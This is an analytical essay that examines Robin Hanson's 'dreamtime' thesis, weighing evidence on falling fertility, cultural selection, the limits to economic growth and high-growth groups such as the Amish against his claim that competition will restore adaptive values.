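# The dreamtime thesis: are present human values a passing anomaly that competition will end?

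## What Hanson's dreamtime essay claims

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people in today's rich societies live in a brief exception in human history, which he calls the dreamtime. Wealth and rapid change let them act on beliefs and values that do nothing for the number of descendants they leave. He argues that most behaviour suited people's conditions before this era and will do so again afterwards, because groups whose values help them multiply will outgrow other groups. The thesis draws on evolutionary biology and economics, along with a good deal of speculation about the very distant future. If it is right, much that people now care about, from small families to democracy, may be temporary.

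Hanson set the idea out in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a short essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He took the title from the English name for a body of Aboriginal Australian belief, and opened with a Wikipedia passage describing the dreamtime as "more real than reality itself" and as the source of Aboriginal society's values, symbols and laws. The English name is a disputed translation. According to The Conversation's *'Dreamtime' and 'The Dreaming'*, Francis Gillen, who ran the post and telegraph station at Alice Springs, translated a religious term of the Arrernte people as "dream times", and the anthropologist Baldwin Spencer popularised the phrase in 1896. "Dream" suggests illusion, but the people who hold these beliefs understand them as reality and as Law. The anthropologist W. E. H. Stanner wrote in *The Dreaming* (1953) that nobody can fix the Dreaming in time: "it was, and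 is, everywhen". He warned against reading a lost Golden Age into it. Hanson's dreamtime is nearly the opposite, since it has a beginning and an end and consists largely of illusions. The two do share the idea that events in the dreamtime set the terms for everyone who comes later.

### Terms

Selection is the process by which traits become more common because their carriers reproduce or spread more than others. Weekly mowing cuts tall dandelions before they seed, so after some years mostly short ones remain. Habits that people teach one another can spread in the same way. If shops that keep careful accounts survive and open branches, careful accounting becomes common, whether or not anyone intended it.

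An adaptive value is one that, in a given environment, leads its holders or their group to leave more lasting descendants or cultural heirs than their rivals do. In a village where the harvest often fails, a household that values storing grain over feasting will lose fewer children than its neighbours. The same thrift may make no difference to a family with a supermarket nearby.

A maladaptive value lowers that long-run success. Suppose a couple care about quiet and travel, and so have one child while their neighbours have four. If this pattern continues for generations and the neighbours' children don't adopt the couple's way of life, the couple's preference for quiet and travel is maladaptive. The term describes an effect and is not a moral judgment, since the couple may be kinder and happier than their neighbours.

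Subsistence level is an income just high enough to keep a population from shrinking. A farm family lives at that level if its land can feed two parents and the two children who will replace them, but not a third child. Hanson expects most people in the far future to live near subsistence and still be "basically happy".

### Foragers, moderns and distant descendants

Hanson starts by comparing us with our foraging ancestors, who lived near subsistence for ages in a vast, fragmented world where growth was slow and contact with distant cultures was rare. They were ignorant of much and held many misconceptions, but these seldom made them much worse off.

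He expects something similar of people in the very distant future. They will probably have spread across space and redesigned their minds and bodies. If they are free to choose where to go and what to become, they will split into many local economies and cultures. Income cannot keep doubling on a finite stock of atoms, so if they are also free to have as many children as they like, population will outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence. People in rich nations now have few children, but Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons that grow much faster than the societies around them. He also expects discovery to be nearly complete by then, with most things worth knowing widely known.

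People today are more like these descendants than like foragers in what they know and in how little contact they have with wild nature. Their fast growth and globally connected economy set them apart from both. But Hanson thinks a much bigger difference is that present lives are "far more dominated by consequential delusions".

Hanson says the far-future part of the comparison is a conditional forecast, since strong central controls on reproduction could prevent the outcome. The 2009 essay goes straight from foragers to modern people and skips the farmers who lived in between, even though the societies that industrial wealth displaced were farming ones. Hanson has since covered this period. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he took as his baseline the many peasant cultures of the 1700s, which poverty, war and famine kept under strong selection.

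### Why the present breeds "delusions"

Most of Hanson's seven reasons rest on an idea that he explained more fully in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* (2021). Evolution left people with rules of behaviour that worked where their ancestors lived but may fail elsewhere. In his example, humans could have evolved to recognise water by smell or by feel, and it made no difference which as long as the two always went together. If people are then offered a liquid that smells like water but does not feel like it, those who go by smell will drink it and those who go by feel will refuse.

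Two of the seven reasons concern wealth directly. The simpler is that wealth makes mistakes less dangerous. A subsistence farmer who plants by a bad theory may starve, whereas a well-paid office worker can be wrong about nearly anything and still live a long life. This explains how errors survive, but not why people fall into some errors rather than others. Hanson explains that by signalling, meaning behaviour that shows others one's qualities or loyalties. Few physical goods last from good times into bad ones, he reasons, but allies and reputation do. So humans evolved to spend more on leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism in good times, and by ancestral standards the whole modern era is a good time.

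He has developed the point about wealth twice since. In *Dreamtime Social Games* (2019) he argued that societies under threat give status to useful people, such as hunters in a famine or warriors in a war, while secure ones drift towards rewarding wit, beauty and taste. He gave Versailles and Google as examples of secure societies. The 2021 post adds a cause he thought he had missed. Before industry, average wealth differed little between societies, so people could judge their rank by how much they had. Now nearly everyone in a rich country has a lot, so they feel high-ranking and act like it, getting more schooling, engaging more in politics and having children later. Hanson later noted a difficulty, which is that the account works only if people have many children once they really do reach the top. Whatever cue set off that behaviour in ancient kings must therefore be missing today.

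The remaining reasons have more to do with change, scale and technology. Knowledge has grown so fast, and upset so much, that many people think anything is possible and nothing is a delusion. Signalling has also become more costly, regardless of whether times are good or bad. Hanson says people misread their own motives. They believe they pay doctors to make a relative well, when they are largely showing that they care. They also overrate their own abilities, which persuades others to trust them. Such illusions suited ancestral life and did little harm there, but they are less suited to a world that keeps changing.

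Another cause is abstract thinking. Hanson distinguishes a "near" mode of thought, built for practical decisions about things close by, from a "far" mode, built more for looking good while talking about distant things. Checking whether there are enough onions for tonight's dinner is near thinking, and discussing the duties of a good host is far thinking. Modern life puts many important matters at a distance, so people rely on far thinking, which leaves room for attractive falsehoods.

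This is now the weakest item on the list. It draws on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about whatever is remote in space or time, unlikely, or socially distant. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), a multi-lab study, tested four of the theory's basic predictions on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions and found limited evidence for the theory. The effect of social distance ran opposite to the prediction, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for a confound. Hanson's argument also requires that abstract thought evolved to impress, which these studies did not test. Still, part of his point does not depend on a theory of mental modes. Someone who is wrong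 about their bicycle's brakes soon finds out, while a voter who is wrong about monetary policy suffers almost no consequences from the mistake.

One of the last two causes is drugs and art, and the other is professional persuasion. Our ancestors took drugs or listened to music now and then, in places where they could safely drop their guard, such as around a campfire. Today drugs are cheap, stories fill much of the day, and specialists make both into what Hanson calls super-stimuli, which trigger an evolved taste more strongly than anything in the environment that shaped it. Humans also evolved to be persuaded by eloquence, drama and repetition as well as logic, perhaps because this once helped them ally with high-status people. Today's storytellers are far more skilled than any in an ancestral band, and they choose their stories for their own reasons or their patrons'.

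### Four claims in one story

Hanson tells this as one story, but it contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Hanson makes a historical claim that present values are unusual, and his main evidence is low birth rates amid plenty. Whether wealth is the cause is a separate question. He summed up his thesis in 2019 with the words "because we are rich", but his own list of seven causes is broader, and several of them would continue to operate if incomes collapsed while television, mass politics and professional persuaders remained. Somebody could therefore accept that modern values are odd but attribute this to mass media or the speed of change.

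The claim that competition will end these values is a forecast that depends on the freedoms already mentioned. Even if present values are unusual and a product of wealth, they could last if people found a way to limit the growth of groups that do not share them.

Finally, Hanson describes the return as a recovery of good sense, in which adaptation restores "a clear-headed relation between behavior and reality". This is the least supported of the four, because adaptive behaviour doesn't require accurate beliefs. Hanson's own foragers were full of misconceptions and still behaved adaptively, and an overconfident person's inflated self-image can win allies. If useful illusions survived selection for so long, they may well do so again. Hanson does have a different reason to expect clear-sighted descendants, which is that by then most things worth knowing will be known and minds will be able to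 inspect themselves completely. But that is a guess about the progress of knowledge. It would apply equally to a population that capped its numbers and stayed rich, so it cannot show that adaptive values bring clarity.

### False beliefs and non-adaptive values

The idea of a return to clear-headedness gets much of its appeal from the word "delusions", which Hanson uses for two quite different things. He defines consequential delusions as "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter".

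Hanson's complaint about medicine fits the ordinary meaning of the word. He holds that rich societies spend vast sums on extra medicine that does not make them healthier. If so, a patient who buys such treatment to get well has made a mistake by their own standard. Good evidence would give them a reason to stop without changing what they care about.

Hanson also faults people for having too few children, but this need not involve a factual mistake. Descendants will shake their heads, he writes, because people took "far less than full advantage of the reproductive opportunities our wealth offered". A woman who has one child and spends her forties writing novels may know exactly how many grandchildren she is giving up. She would be in error only if leaving many descendants were her aim, or ought to be, and the 2009 essay argues for neither.

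Some of his cases fall between the two. He objects to democracy because it gives weight to the "fleeting delusory thoughts of the median voter" over the considered opinions of experts. Evidence that experts choose better would weaken the case for valuing democracy as a means to better policy, but someone who values having a say for its own sake could accept that evidence and still value it.

Hanson's later remarks fit poorly with his earlier vocabulary. In the 2025 interview, he said that morals can be adaptive, in that cultures that adopt them win, but that he sees no objective way to agree on the right ones. On that view, "non-adaptive" cannot mean "mistaken". He had already conceded in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) that he had let the issue of delusions distract him, though his complaint was that it had kept him from thinking through how culture changes.

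### The ending

Hanson does not celebrate this return. He writes the last part of the essay from the perspective of the descendants, who are amazed at the politics and religion of their rich ancestors and remain fascinated by the period. They remember that history depended on a few choices about coordination, perhaps over global warming, nuclear weapons, bioterror or "rampaging robots", which people made under the influence of strange delusions. The result may have been wonderful or horrible, and may have permanently changed what later generations could do. So the dreamtime becomes a favourite setting for fiction about a few clear-eyed heroes among "strange rich clowns".

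He suggests that the most dramatic of these stories will be tragedies about advocates of the dreamtime who foresaw the "slow stable adaptive eons" ahead, were horrified, and fought passionately but in vain to prevent them. These people fit awkwardly into his theory of delusion because they understand their situation fully and share his forecast. They oppose that future only because of their values, so his definition counts them as deluded even though they are clear-sighted in any ordinary sense. He also assumes they will fail, although near the start of the essay he allowed that strong central controls might stop the return, and such controls are presumably what they would try to build.

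## Has wealth made human values maladaptive?

The case that modern values are maladaptive rests mostly on falling birth rates. Hanson's list of what will baffle our descendants begins with the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that has accompanied rising wealth. Usually, fewer infants die while parents keep having large families, so the population booms, and couples start having fewer children some generations later.

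The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a single year's birth rates. In a rich country without migration, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population steady.

### How far births have fallen

The American fertility rate fell from 3.65 in 1960 to a record low of 1.57 in 2025 (Chamie, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, 2026). The European Union's rate fell to 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its series began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). Singapore's rate reached 0.87 in 2025, and South Korea's is still around 0.8 even after two years of rises (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

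Small differences in fertility rates compound quickly. If the American rate stayed at 1.57 births per woman and nobody immigrated, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, about a twentieth of the population would remain. At Singapore's rate, a population would shrink by more than four-fifths in two generations.

Fertility has fallen in poorer countries too. The world average dropped from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say they think humanity as a whole is now probably below replacement, which they put nearer 2.2 worldwide because more children die in poor countries. In the UN's central projection, that doesn't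 happen for another two decades. Africa is the main exception, with an average of 4.1, though national averages there range from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*.

A single year's fertility rate can mislead because a woman who has her first child at 34 instead of 26 lowers the rate in the years between, even if she ends up with two children. Geruso and Spears therefore counted the children that cohorts, meaning women born in the same years, had over their whole lives. Where cohort rates have fallen low, they have not recovered. Smaller families and more childlessness both contributed to the decline. Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026), in *The Economics of Childlessness*, estimate that at current rates of first births, 45% of women in South Korea would never have a child, as would more than a third in Finland, Japan and Spain.

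Forecasters mostly expect low fertility to last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 130 countries and territories, 44 of which had fertility rates below 1.5 children per woman in 2023. In its central projections, all 44 are still below that level in 2038, while the UN expects nine of them to have reached it by then.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether parents who raise two children and educate them well end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who raise six and can give them little. *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (2012) traced the descendants of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of small families had better schooling and incomes across four generations, but there were not more of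 them. People who had more children generally had more descendants later on.

I know of no more direct evidence that a preference for small families is maladaptive in Hanson's sense.

It covers only Sweden, though, over a century without famine or invasion. If education and money protect a family line mainly in disasters, data from that period would not show the benefit.

### When the rich had more children

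In pre-industrial England, by contrast, richer men left more surviving children. The economic historian Gregory Clark and his colleague Gillian Hamilton, in *Survival of the Richest* (2006), used wills from 1585 to 1638, which record both a man's property and the children who outlived him. The richest men left twice as many surviving children as the poorest in the sample, and older records showed the same pattern back to 1250. Wills leave out most of the truly poor, so the comparison is between the rich and men of modest means. Clark built his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) around the finding. He and Neil Cummins later found that better-off English families began having fewer children at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, a century before the national birth rate fell.

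Hanson's historical claim depends on a contrast between Tudor England and today. In Tudor England, habits that made a man prosper also tended to give him heirs. Thrift and hard work still make people prosper, but they no longer have much effect on how many children people have.

The surplus children of the rich could not all stay rich, so merchants' sons became petty traders and craftsmen's sons became labourers. Clark argued that they took patience, diligence and literacy down the social scale with them, by upbringing and perhaps by genes, until the whole country had the habits that made the Industrial Revolution possible. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2008) attacked this argument in *You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me*. She accepted the evidence that the rich had more children and that everyone later grew richer, but objected that Clark never measured the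 steps between.

In Clark's account, parents pass values to their children, like eye colour. McCloskey objects that people also learned values from preachers, schools and the hundreds of handbooks that publishers sold to young men in business. Her own Norwegian ancestors were poor, but they were reading by the late sixteenth century because of the Reformation. Rich men also did not reliably hold the values that Clark credits them with. A London wool merchant of 1400 spent much of his effort protecting a monopoly, and could well have taught his sons to do the same.

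McCloskey quotes the economist Samuel Bowles, who took a trait with a heritability of 0.26, meaning that genes account for about a quarter of the variation between people. The correlation between relatives halves with each generation, so between a man and his great-grandson it is 0.26 divided by eight, or about 0.03. An advantage that fades this fast cannot reshape a nation over centuries. Clark later gave a partial answer in *The Son Also Rises* (2014), where he tracked rare surnames and estimated that families keep roughly three-quarters of their social standing from one generation to the next. That would leave a correlation of about 0.4 after three generations. Other economists dispute his method, and social standing is not the same thing as values.

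Hanson does not need Clark's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, but he does need something like its middle step, because he holds that selection kept pre-industrial values adaptive. If McCloskey is right about how people acquired their values, differences in family size influenced those values less than Clark's numbers suggest. Selection between whole communities, through famine and conquest, could have kept values adaptive instead, but Clark's wills are not evidence for that.

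### Is wealth the cause?

If wealth makes people want fewer children, the rich should be leading the decline, as they did in England around 1800, but today they often aren't. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950, separating a worldwide trend from country-specific trends. The worldwide component peaked in 1978. The recent falls come from the country trends, of which 219 point down, and not one of them has flattened out yet. Fertility is dropping fastest outside the rich world, and among women with little money or schooling. Colombia's fertility rate is 1.06, Iran's 1.44 and Turkey's 1.48, all below the American rate, according to AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*. Within countries, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and more educated people to have more children than others.

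Hanson could reply that nearly everyone is now rich by the standard that matters to him. Colombia is several times richer per head than England was in 1800, and a poor household in Bogotá doesn't expect famine. Chad, one of the poorest countries on earth, still has six births per woman. Perhaps wealth works as a threshold, and fertility above it depends on other things.

Even an income threshold for falling birth rates is hard to find in the European record. French couples began limiting births in the late eighteenth century, when France was poorer than England and about a hundred years before English couples did. A Princeton project led by the demographer Ansley Coale mapped the decline province by province and found that neighbouring areas that shared a language tended to start at similar times, even when their economies differed. That looks more like an idea spreading than like families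 each responding to their own incomes.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urban life, and found that none of them explained the pattern. They were left with changing preferences and norms "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modernity itself is the cause. A society of large organisations and formal credentials makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to remain childless, and a country can adopt exams and office careers well before it has much money.

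The economist Claudia Goldin emphasizes old values that were slow to change, whereas Hanson emphasizes new values that wealth allowed to grow. The countries with the lowest birth rates today tend to be those that grew rich very fast in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation. Their citizens' beliefs and traditions changed more slowly than their economies, which caused conflict between generations and between men and women. For example, a woman with a demanding job might decide against a second child because her husband still expects her to do all the housework.

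Nunn's *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (2022) models how old values become maladaptive. In each generation, people choose between two actions, only one of which suits the current state of the world. Their choice raises or lowers their payoff by *β*, depending on whether it suits the world. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, and copying itself doesn't reduce their payoff. Everyone else learns the right action for themselves, which lowers their payoff by *κ*. With probability *Δ* per generation, a shock resets the world, and the old action may no longer suit it. Tradition survives as long as *κ*/*β* is greater than *Δ*, that is, as long as the burden of learning is large compared with how often shocks occur. The share of traditionalists then settles at (*κ* − *Δβ*) / (*κ*(1 − *Δ*)).

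Suppose a good choice is worth 10 and learning reduces the payoff by 4. If the chance of a shock is one in ten, about 83% of people follow tradition. If it is three in ten, only 36% do. Three generations after a shock hits a society in which 80% follow tradition, about half the people still behave in ways suited to the old conditions. None of this requires anyone to be rich. Nunn's clearest example, from the economist David Atkin, is Indians who move to another state and still prefer the foods of their old one, although those foods now cost more. The worst affected consumed 7% fewer calories than they would have on the local diet, in a country where many children are malnourished.

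Rapid change can make values maladaptive among the poor as well as the rich. Industrial wealth brought the fastest change in history, so the effects of wealth and of rapid change are hard to separate in the historical record. In later work, Hanson gives more weight to cultural drift, meaning change in shared values that selection between cultures no longer corrects.

Singapore's government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, yet annual births there have dropped below 30,000 for the first time. This counts against the view that people want larger families but can't afford them. It is consistent with Hanson's view, since he would not expect extra money to make people behave more like their ancestors. Geruso and Spears add that such policies can change annual births considerably, because couples have children sooner, while barely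 changing how many children women have in the end.

### Security and what people say they value

The best evidence that wealth affects values other than family size comes from surveys. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used two decades of the World Values Survey, which covered about eighty societies with 85% of the world's people, to place each society on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious authority and deference to parents, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values to "self-expression" values and combines answers to questions such as whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, whether the respondent would sign a petition, and whether most people can be trusted.

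Rich societies scored higher on both scales. Inglehart's explanation, which he had been developing since the 1970s, is that people value most what was scarce when they were growing up. Someone who was hungry at ten still puts economic security first at fifty, so a country's values shift mainly as secure generations replace insecure ones. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia and several of its neighbours moved back towards survival values. This shows that values also shift back when security falls, which a general drift towards modern ideas would not predict.

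Wealth did not fully explain values here either. Historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian societies still formed distinct clusters at similar incomes, and Americans were much more traditional than their wealth would suggest. In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart later argued that societies in which many infants died needed strict norms that pushed women towards motherhood and condemned sex that could not produce children. Once most infants survived, people could relax those norms without the population collapsing. On this account, relaxing them was at first a sensible response to safer conditions, and became a problem for reproduction only when births fell below replacement.

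The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation for one part of the shift, the growing concern for outsiders. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) they argue that humans evolved to become clannish and suspicious of strangers when they met signs of danger, such as violent neighbours, unfamiliar diseases or competition for scarce food. Where those signs are absent, people can develop a more inclusive morality, which Buchanan and Powell call a luxury good. Similarly, some species of water flea grow protective spines only if they sense predators in the water.

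The account explains relapses as well as progress. A politician who persuades people that a minority carries disease or plans violence can set off the old response even in a safe country. The evidence is hard to interpret, however, because places with more infectious disease also tend to be poorer and worse governed. Comparing countries therefore cannot easily show which of these makes people wary of strangers. External danger can also lead a nation to include more of its own people. Britain gave most women over thirty the vote in 1918, at the end of the bloodiest war it had fought.

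Buchanan and Powell's account fits the claim that modern values depend on wealth better than the claim that they are maladaptive. If people evolved to be open in safe conditions, that openness presumably benefited their ancestors, perhaps through trade and marriage with other groups. Modern tolerance could still be maladaptive if today's safety is deceptive or lasts much longer than safety ever did before, but it is not simply an error whose consequences wealth prevents. A later section discusses whether a value loses authority because it depends on wealth.

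### A return to the forager's ways?

Since 2010, Hanson has argued that modern people are largely going back to the attitudes of foragers. Farming societies, he says, tied people to small groups in a hostile world, under elites who ruled by tradition and power and felt no need to justify their rule. Forager bands talked problems over until they agreed, and, as the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued, their weaker members joined forces to stop anyone from dominating them. In Hanson's account, people behaved like farmers while farming required it, and wealth now lets them return to what comes more naturally, including equality, long public discussion, and a dislike of open competition.

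Hanson tested this in *Staying Like Foragers*, a May 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He asked three large language models each to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score every change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Averaged over the models, these are the shares of classifiable changes that went towards foraging:

| Period | Towards forager ways |
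|---|---|
| 1400–1726 | 37% |
| 1726–1826 | 59% |
| 1826–1926 | 65% |
| 1926–2026 | 89% |

Hanson calls the theory "quite explanatory" for the last century but weaker for the two before it. The rise roughly matches the growth of Western wealth, but also the growth of cities, schooling and mass media. Hanson himself adds better connections and more education to explain the recent trends.

The test covers only the cultural changes the models listed, and those lists reflect what people have written about each period. A model asked about the twentieth century will readily name civil rights, women's entry into the professions and gay marriage, because historians and journalists have written so much about them. It is less likely to name the spread of standardised testing or of salaried work under a boss, which look more like farming. The same models then scored the changes, and their training text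 probably included Boehm and Hanson. The three models were also trained on much the same text, so their scores are not independent.

The middle figures are also close to an even split. With 100 independent changes, chance would typically move a result by about five points, so 59% would be weak evidence of any direction. The jump to 89% is too large for chance to explain. A better test would have historians list the changes without knowing the theory. It would also score the changes against a rival description, such as "more typical of city dwellers", to see whether the forager label fits better.

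If the pattern is real, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that present values are an anomaly. Humans foraged for most of their existence, so farming values would be the exception, and people today would be holding old values in a new setting. Boehm's picture of foragers does not fit all of them, since some, such as the peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, had hereditary nobles and slaves.

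Birth rates are the best evidence that modern values are maladaptive, but they are also the worst fit for the idea that modern people have returned to forager attitudes. The demographer Nancy Howell found that women among the Dobe !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, had on average between four and five children. That is low for a people without modern contraception, but about three times the American rate. A return to forager attitudes therefore cannot explain low modern birth rates on its own.

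### Adaptive for whom, and for how long

Even if small families are maladaptive, it does not follow that the many other values Hanson indicts, such as democracy, religious tolerance and concern for strangers, are too. These values spread for a long time while birth rates were high. Great Britain's population roughly quadrupled between the censuses of 1801 and 1911, even though millions of people emigrated. In the same period Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire, removed many legal burdens on Catholics and Jews, and gave the vote to a large share of working men. Liberal values therefore do not seem to have prevented people in nineteenth-century Britain from leaving descendants.

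Liberal societies also did well against their rivals. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won most of the wars they had fought since 1816. They argued that this was mainly because elected leaders are careful to pick wars they can win and democratic soldiers fight better. Critics answer that democracies have often been richer or had powerful allies, and that their largest victory, in 1945, depended heavily on the Soviet Union. But values that help a country grow rich and attract allies still help it survive, even if they lead its people to have fewer children.

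Whether that makes it adaptive depends on whether we look at families, countries or the norm itself. A couple with one child shrinks its family line, but their country may gain if it uses their skills and taxes to defend itself and takes in immigrants whose children grow up with its customs. The small-family norm itself has spread to some 110 countries with fertility below 2.1, including many whose people share few ancestors with those who first adopted it. The term "adaptive" covers cultural heirs as well as biological ones, so a norm that shrinks its followers' family lines can still be adaptive if it wins enough converts. Celibate priests have sustained the Catholic Church this way for centuries, but they depend on other people's children, and a norm that reaches everyone eventually has no such children left to recruit.

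Whether a value is maladaptive depends just as much on the period considered, so the claim is incomplete without one. Between 1800 and today the world's population grew from about one billion to more than eight billion, and anyone measuring in 1960 would have called the societies that industrialised first a spectacular reproductive success. Looking ahead gives the opposite answer. Spears and colleagues (2024) project in *Long-term population projections* that, unless fertility recovers, the whole period in which more than two billion people are alive will be a brief spike in human history. Hanson considers a very long period, and over many centuries the birth figures do favour his view if low fertility lasts. That it will last is a forecast, which no existing data can confirm.

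A norm can also be adaptive for one group in a society at another group's expense. Nunn observes that norms of racial domination probably benefited white people in the American South under slavery and were extremely harmful to Black people. He argues that these norms now also hurt the people who hold them, partly because discrimination wastes talent that the whole economy could use.

Hanson also gives the past too much credit when he says that our ancestors' illusions rarely made them much worse off. Some traditions worked without anyone knowing why. Nunn describes how cooks in Latin America boiled maize with limestone or ash, which protected them from pellagra, a vitamin deficiency disease, and how the Naskapi of eastern Canada chose where to hunt by reading the cracks in a burnt shoulder blade. The Naskapi thought spirits were guiding them, but in effect they were hunting at random, so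 the caribou could not learn to avoid them. But scholars find such cases by studying traditions that survived, and groups whose traditions failed have left fewer descendants to study.

Poor societies have also followed disastrous beliefs and customs, often enough to raise doubts that wealth is what makes values maladaptive. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea spread kuru, a fatal brain disease, by eating their dead relatives at funerals, and in some villages it killed so many women that men heavily outnumbered them. In 1856 a young Xhosa prophet in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, announced that the dead would rise and drive out the British if the people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. Cattle disease and colonial conquest had already made many Xhosa desperate. The historian Jeff Peires estimated that they slaughtered about 400,000 cattle and that some 40,000 people starved. They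 had almost no wealth to cushion the mistake, which made it far deadlier but did not prevent it.

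## How competition could bring adaptive values back

Hanson's forecast requires groups to grow at different rates and children to mostly keep the values they grew up with. It also requires economic growth to slow permanently, because rising wealth could otherwise keep protecting everyone from the effects of maladaptive values. It does not require wealth to have caused all of those values. Some steps in the argument are arithmetic and others rest on population counts, but the last ones are conjecture about minds that do not exist yet.

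### Why growth has to stop

Income per person rises only while total income grows faster than population. In the 2009 essay, Hanson supposes that income doubles once a century, far more slowly than it does now. Over a million years, those 10,000 doublings would multiply income by about 10^3000, which seems impossible in a galaxy of about 10^70 atoms.

If the whole world earned one dollar a year today, and every atom in the galaxy could one day yield a dollar a year, income that doubled every century would reach that ceiling after about 233 doublings, or 23,000 years. Adding the rest of the observable universe, with perhaps 10^80 atoms, would allow only another 3,300 years of growth.

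For growth to last the full million years, each atom would have to yield about 10^2940 times as much as the entire world economy does now. An economist might object that income measures what people value, and that a good song uses no more atoms than a bad one. The conclusion that growth must end therefore depends on both arithmetic and the assumption that there is some limit to the value people can get from an atom. At this scale, that assumption is very hard to reject. The calculation does not show when growth will end, which could be next century or thousands of years from now.

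Once total income has reached its limit, income per person falls only if the population keeps growing. Ten billion people who stopped multiplying could live at that limit indefinitely and be far richer than we are.

Hanson argues in *Future Fertility* that some adaptive values will return. As long as enough people choose their own family size and pay something close to its real cost, he expects a substantial part of the population to inherit, through genes or culture, an inclination to double its numbers at least once a century. With 30 years to a generation, that takes about 2.6 children per woman if all the children keep the inclination. Once the economy doubles more slowly than these people do, income per person falls until they can't afford more children.

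Hanson thinks history supports him, since humans stayed near subsistence until about 1800. The historian Bret Devereaux objects to this kind of reasoning in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), on his blog ACOUP, because the trends Malthus generalised have happened only once in each society that went through them. He expects world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century while living standards keep rising. Both could be right, because Hanson is talking about timescales of a thousand to a million years. Still, Devereaux's point is a good reason not to project a growth rate very far. Malthus cited the young United States, whose population was doubling about every 25 years. At that pace it would have grown from 3.9 million at the 1790 census to about 2.7 billion now, but it has roughly 340 million people, even after mass immigration.

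Subsistence doesn't have to mean hunger, either. English couples in the seventeenth century usually waited to marry until they could afford their own household, so births fell in hard times and ordinary people stayed somewhat above the bare minimum. Hanson would answer that a group willing to marry on less will outgrow the cautious one. That depends on whether the group's children are also willing to marry on less. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, gives an initial list of six other possible ways to avoid the fall to subsistence.

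### How a small group overtakes a large one

A group of 400,000 people, a little under the number of Amish in North America, would have to grow 20,000-fold to reach 8 billion, which takes about 14.3 doublings.

| Years per doubling | Years from 400,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 20 | 286 |
| 28 | 400 |
| 40 | 572 |
| 100 | 1,429 |

Starting size matters little. A sect of 4,000 people that doubled every 20 years would need only 133 years more than the Amish to reach a given size. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't depend on any group that exists today, and he says nobody can predict much about a particular one, since it may split up or assimilate.

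The Amish are the best real case because they have kept up this pace for so long. Holmes reports in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* that they numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and just under 411,000 in 2025, including those in Canada. Their population therefore doubled about every 20 years. *How Do I Count Thee?* measured the growth of Amish settlements, households, church districts and ordained men separately, and most of these also doubled in about 20 years.

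Amish population growth may be slowing. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the population at 421,200 and repeats the 20-year doubling time, but its numbers since 2017 imply a doubling every 22 years, and the last year's growth of 2.5% implies 28. One year is weak evidence, especially since nobody takes a full census of the Amish. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, notes that some estimates, including the college's, used the number of church districts as a stand-in for people. Since 2017 the number of districts has grown by 39% and the population by 32%, so counting districts would exaggerate the growth.

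### Leavers and falling birth rates

A group with large families can still shrink if too many of its children leave. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) derived the condition for growth in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in the group, so that *F* = 1 is replacement, and let *p* be the share of children who have large families themselves when they grow up. If nobody joins from outside, the group after *t* generations is (*pF*)^*t* times its original size, so it grows only if *pF* is above 1.

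Amish families have five or more children, which makes *F* about 2.5, and at least 85% of the children join the church. So *pF* is about 2.1, and the Amish roughly double each generation. At that family size, they would keep growing as long as more than 40% of their children stayed.

When people also move the other way, the total population can shrink even if high fertility runs strongly in families and one group is well above replacement. Arenberg and colleagues imagine a world in which women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. Of the children born into the high-fertility group, 80% keep its ways, and a quarter of the other children adopt them. The total population then shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

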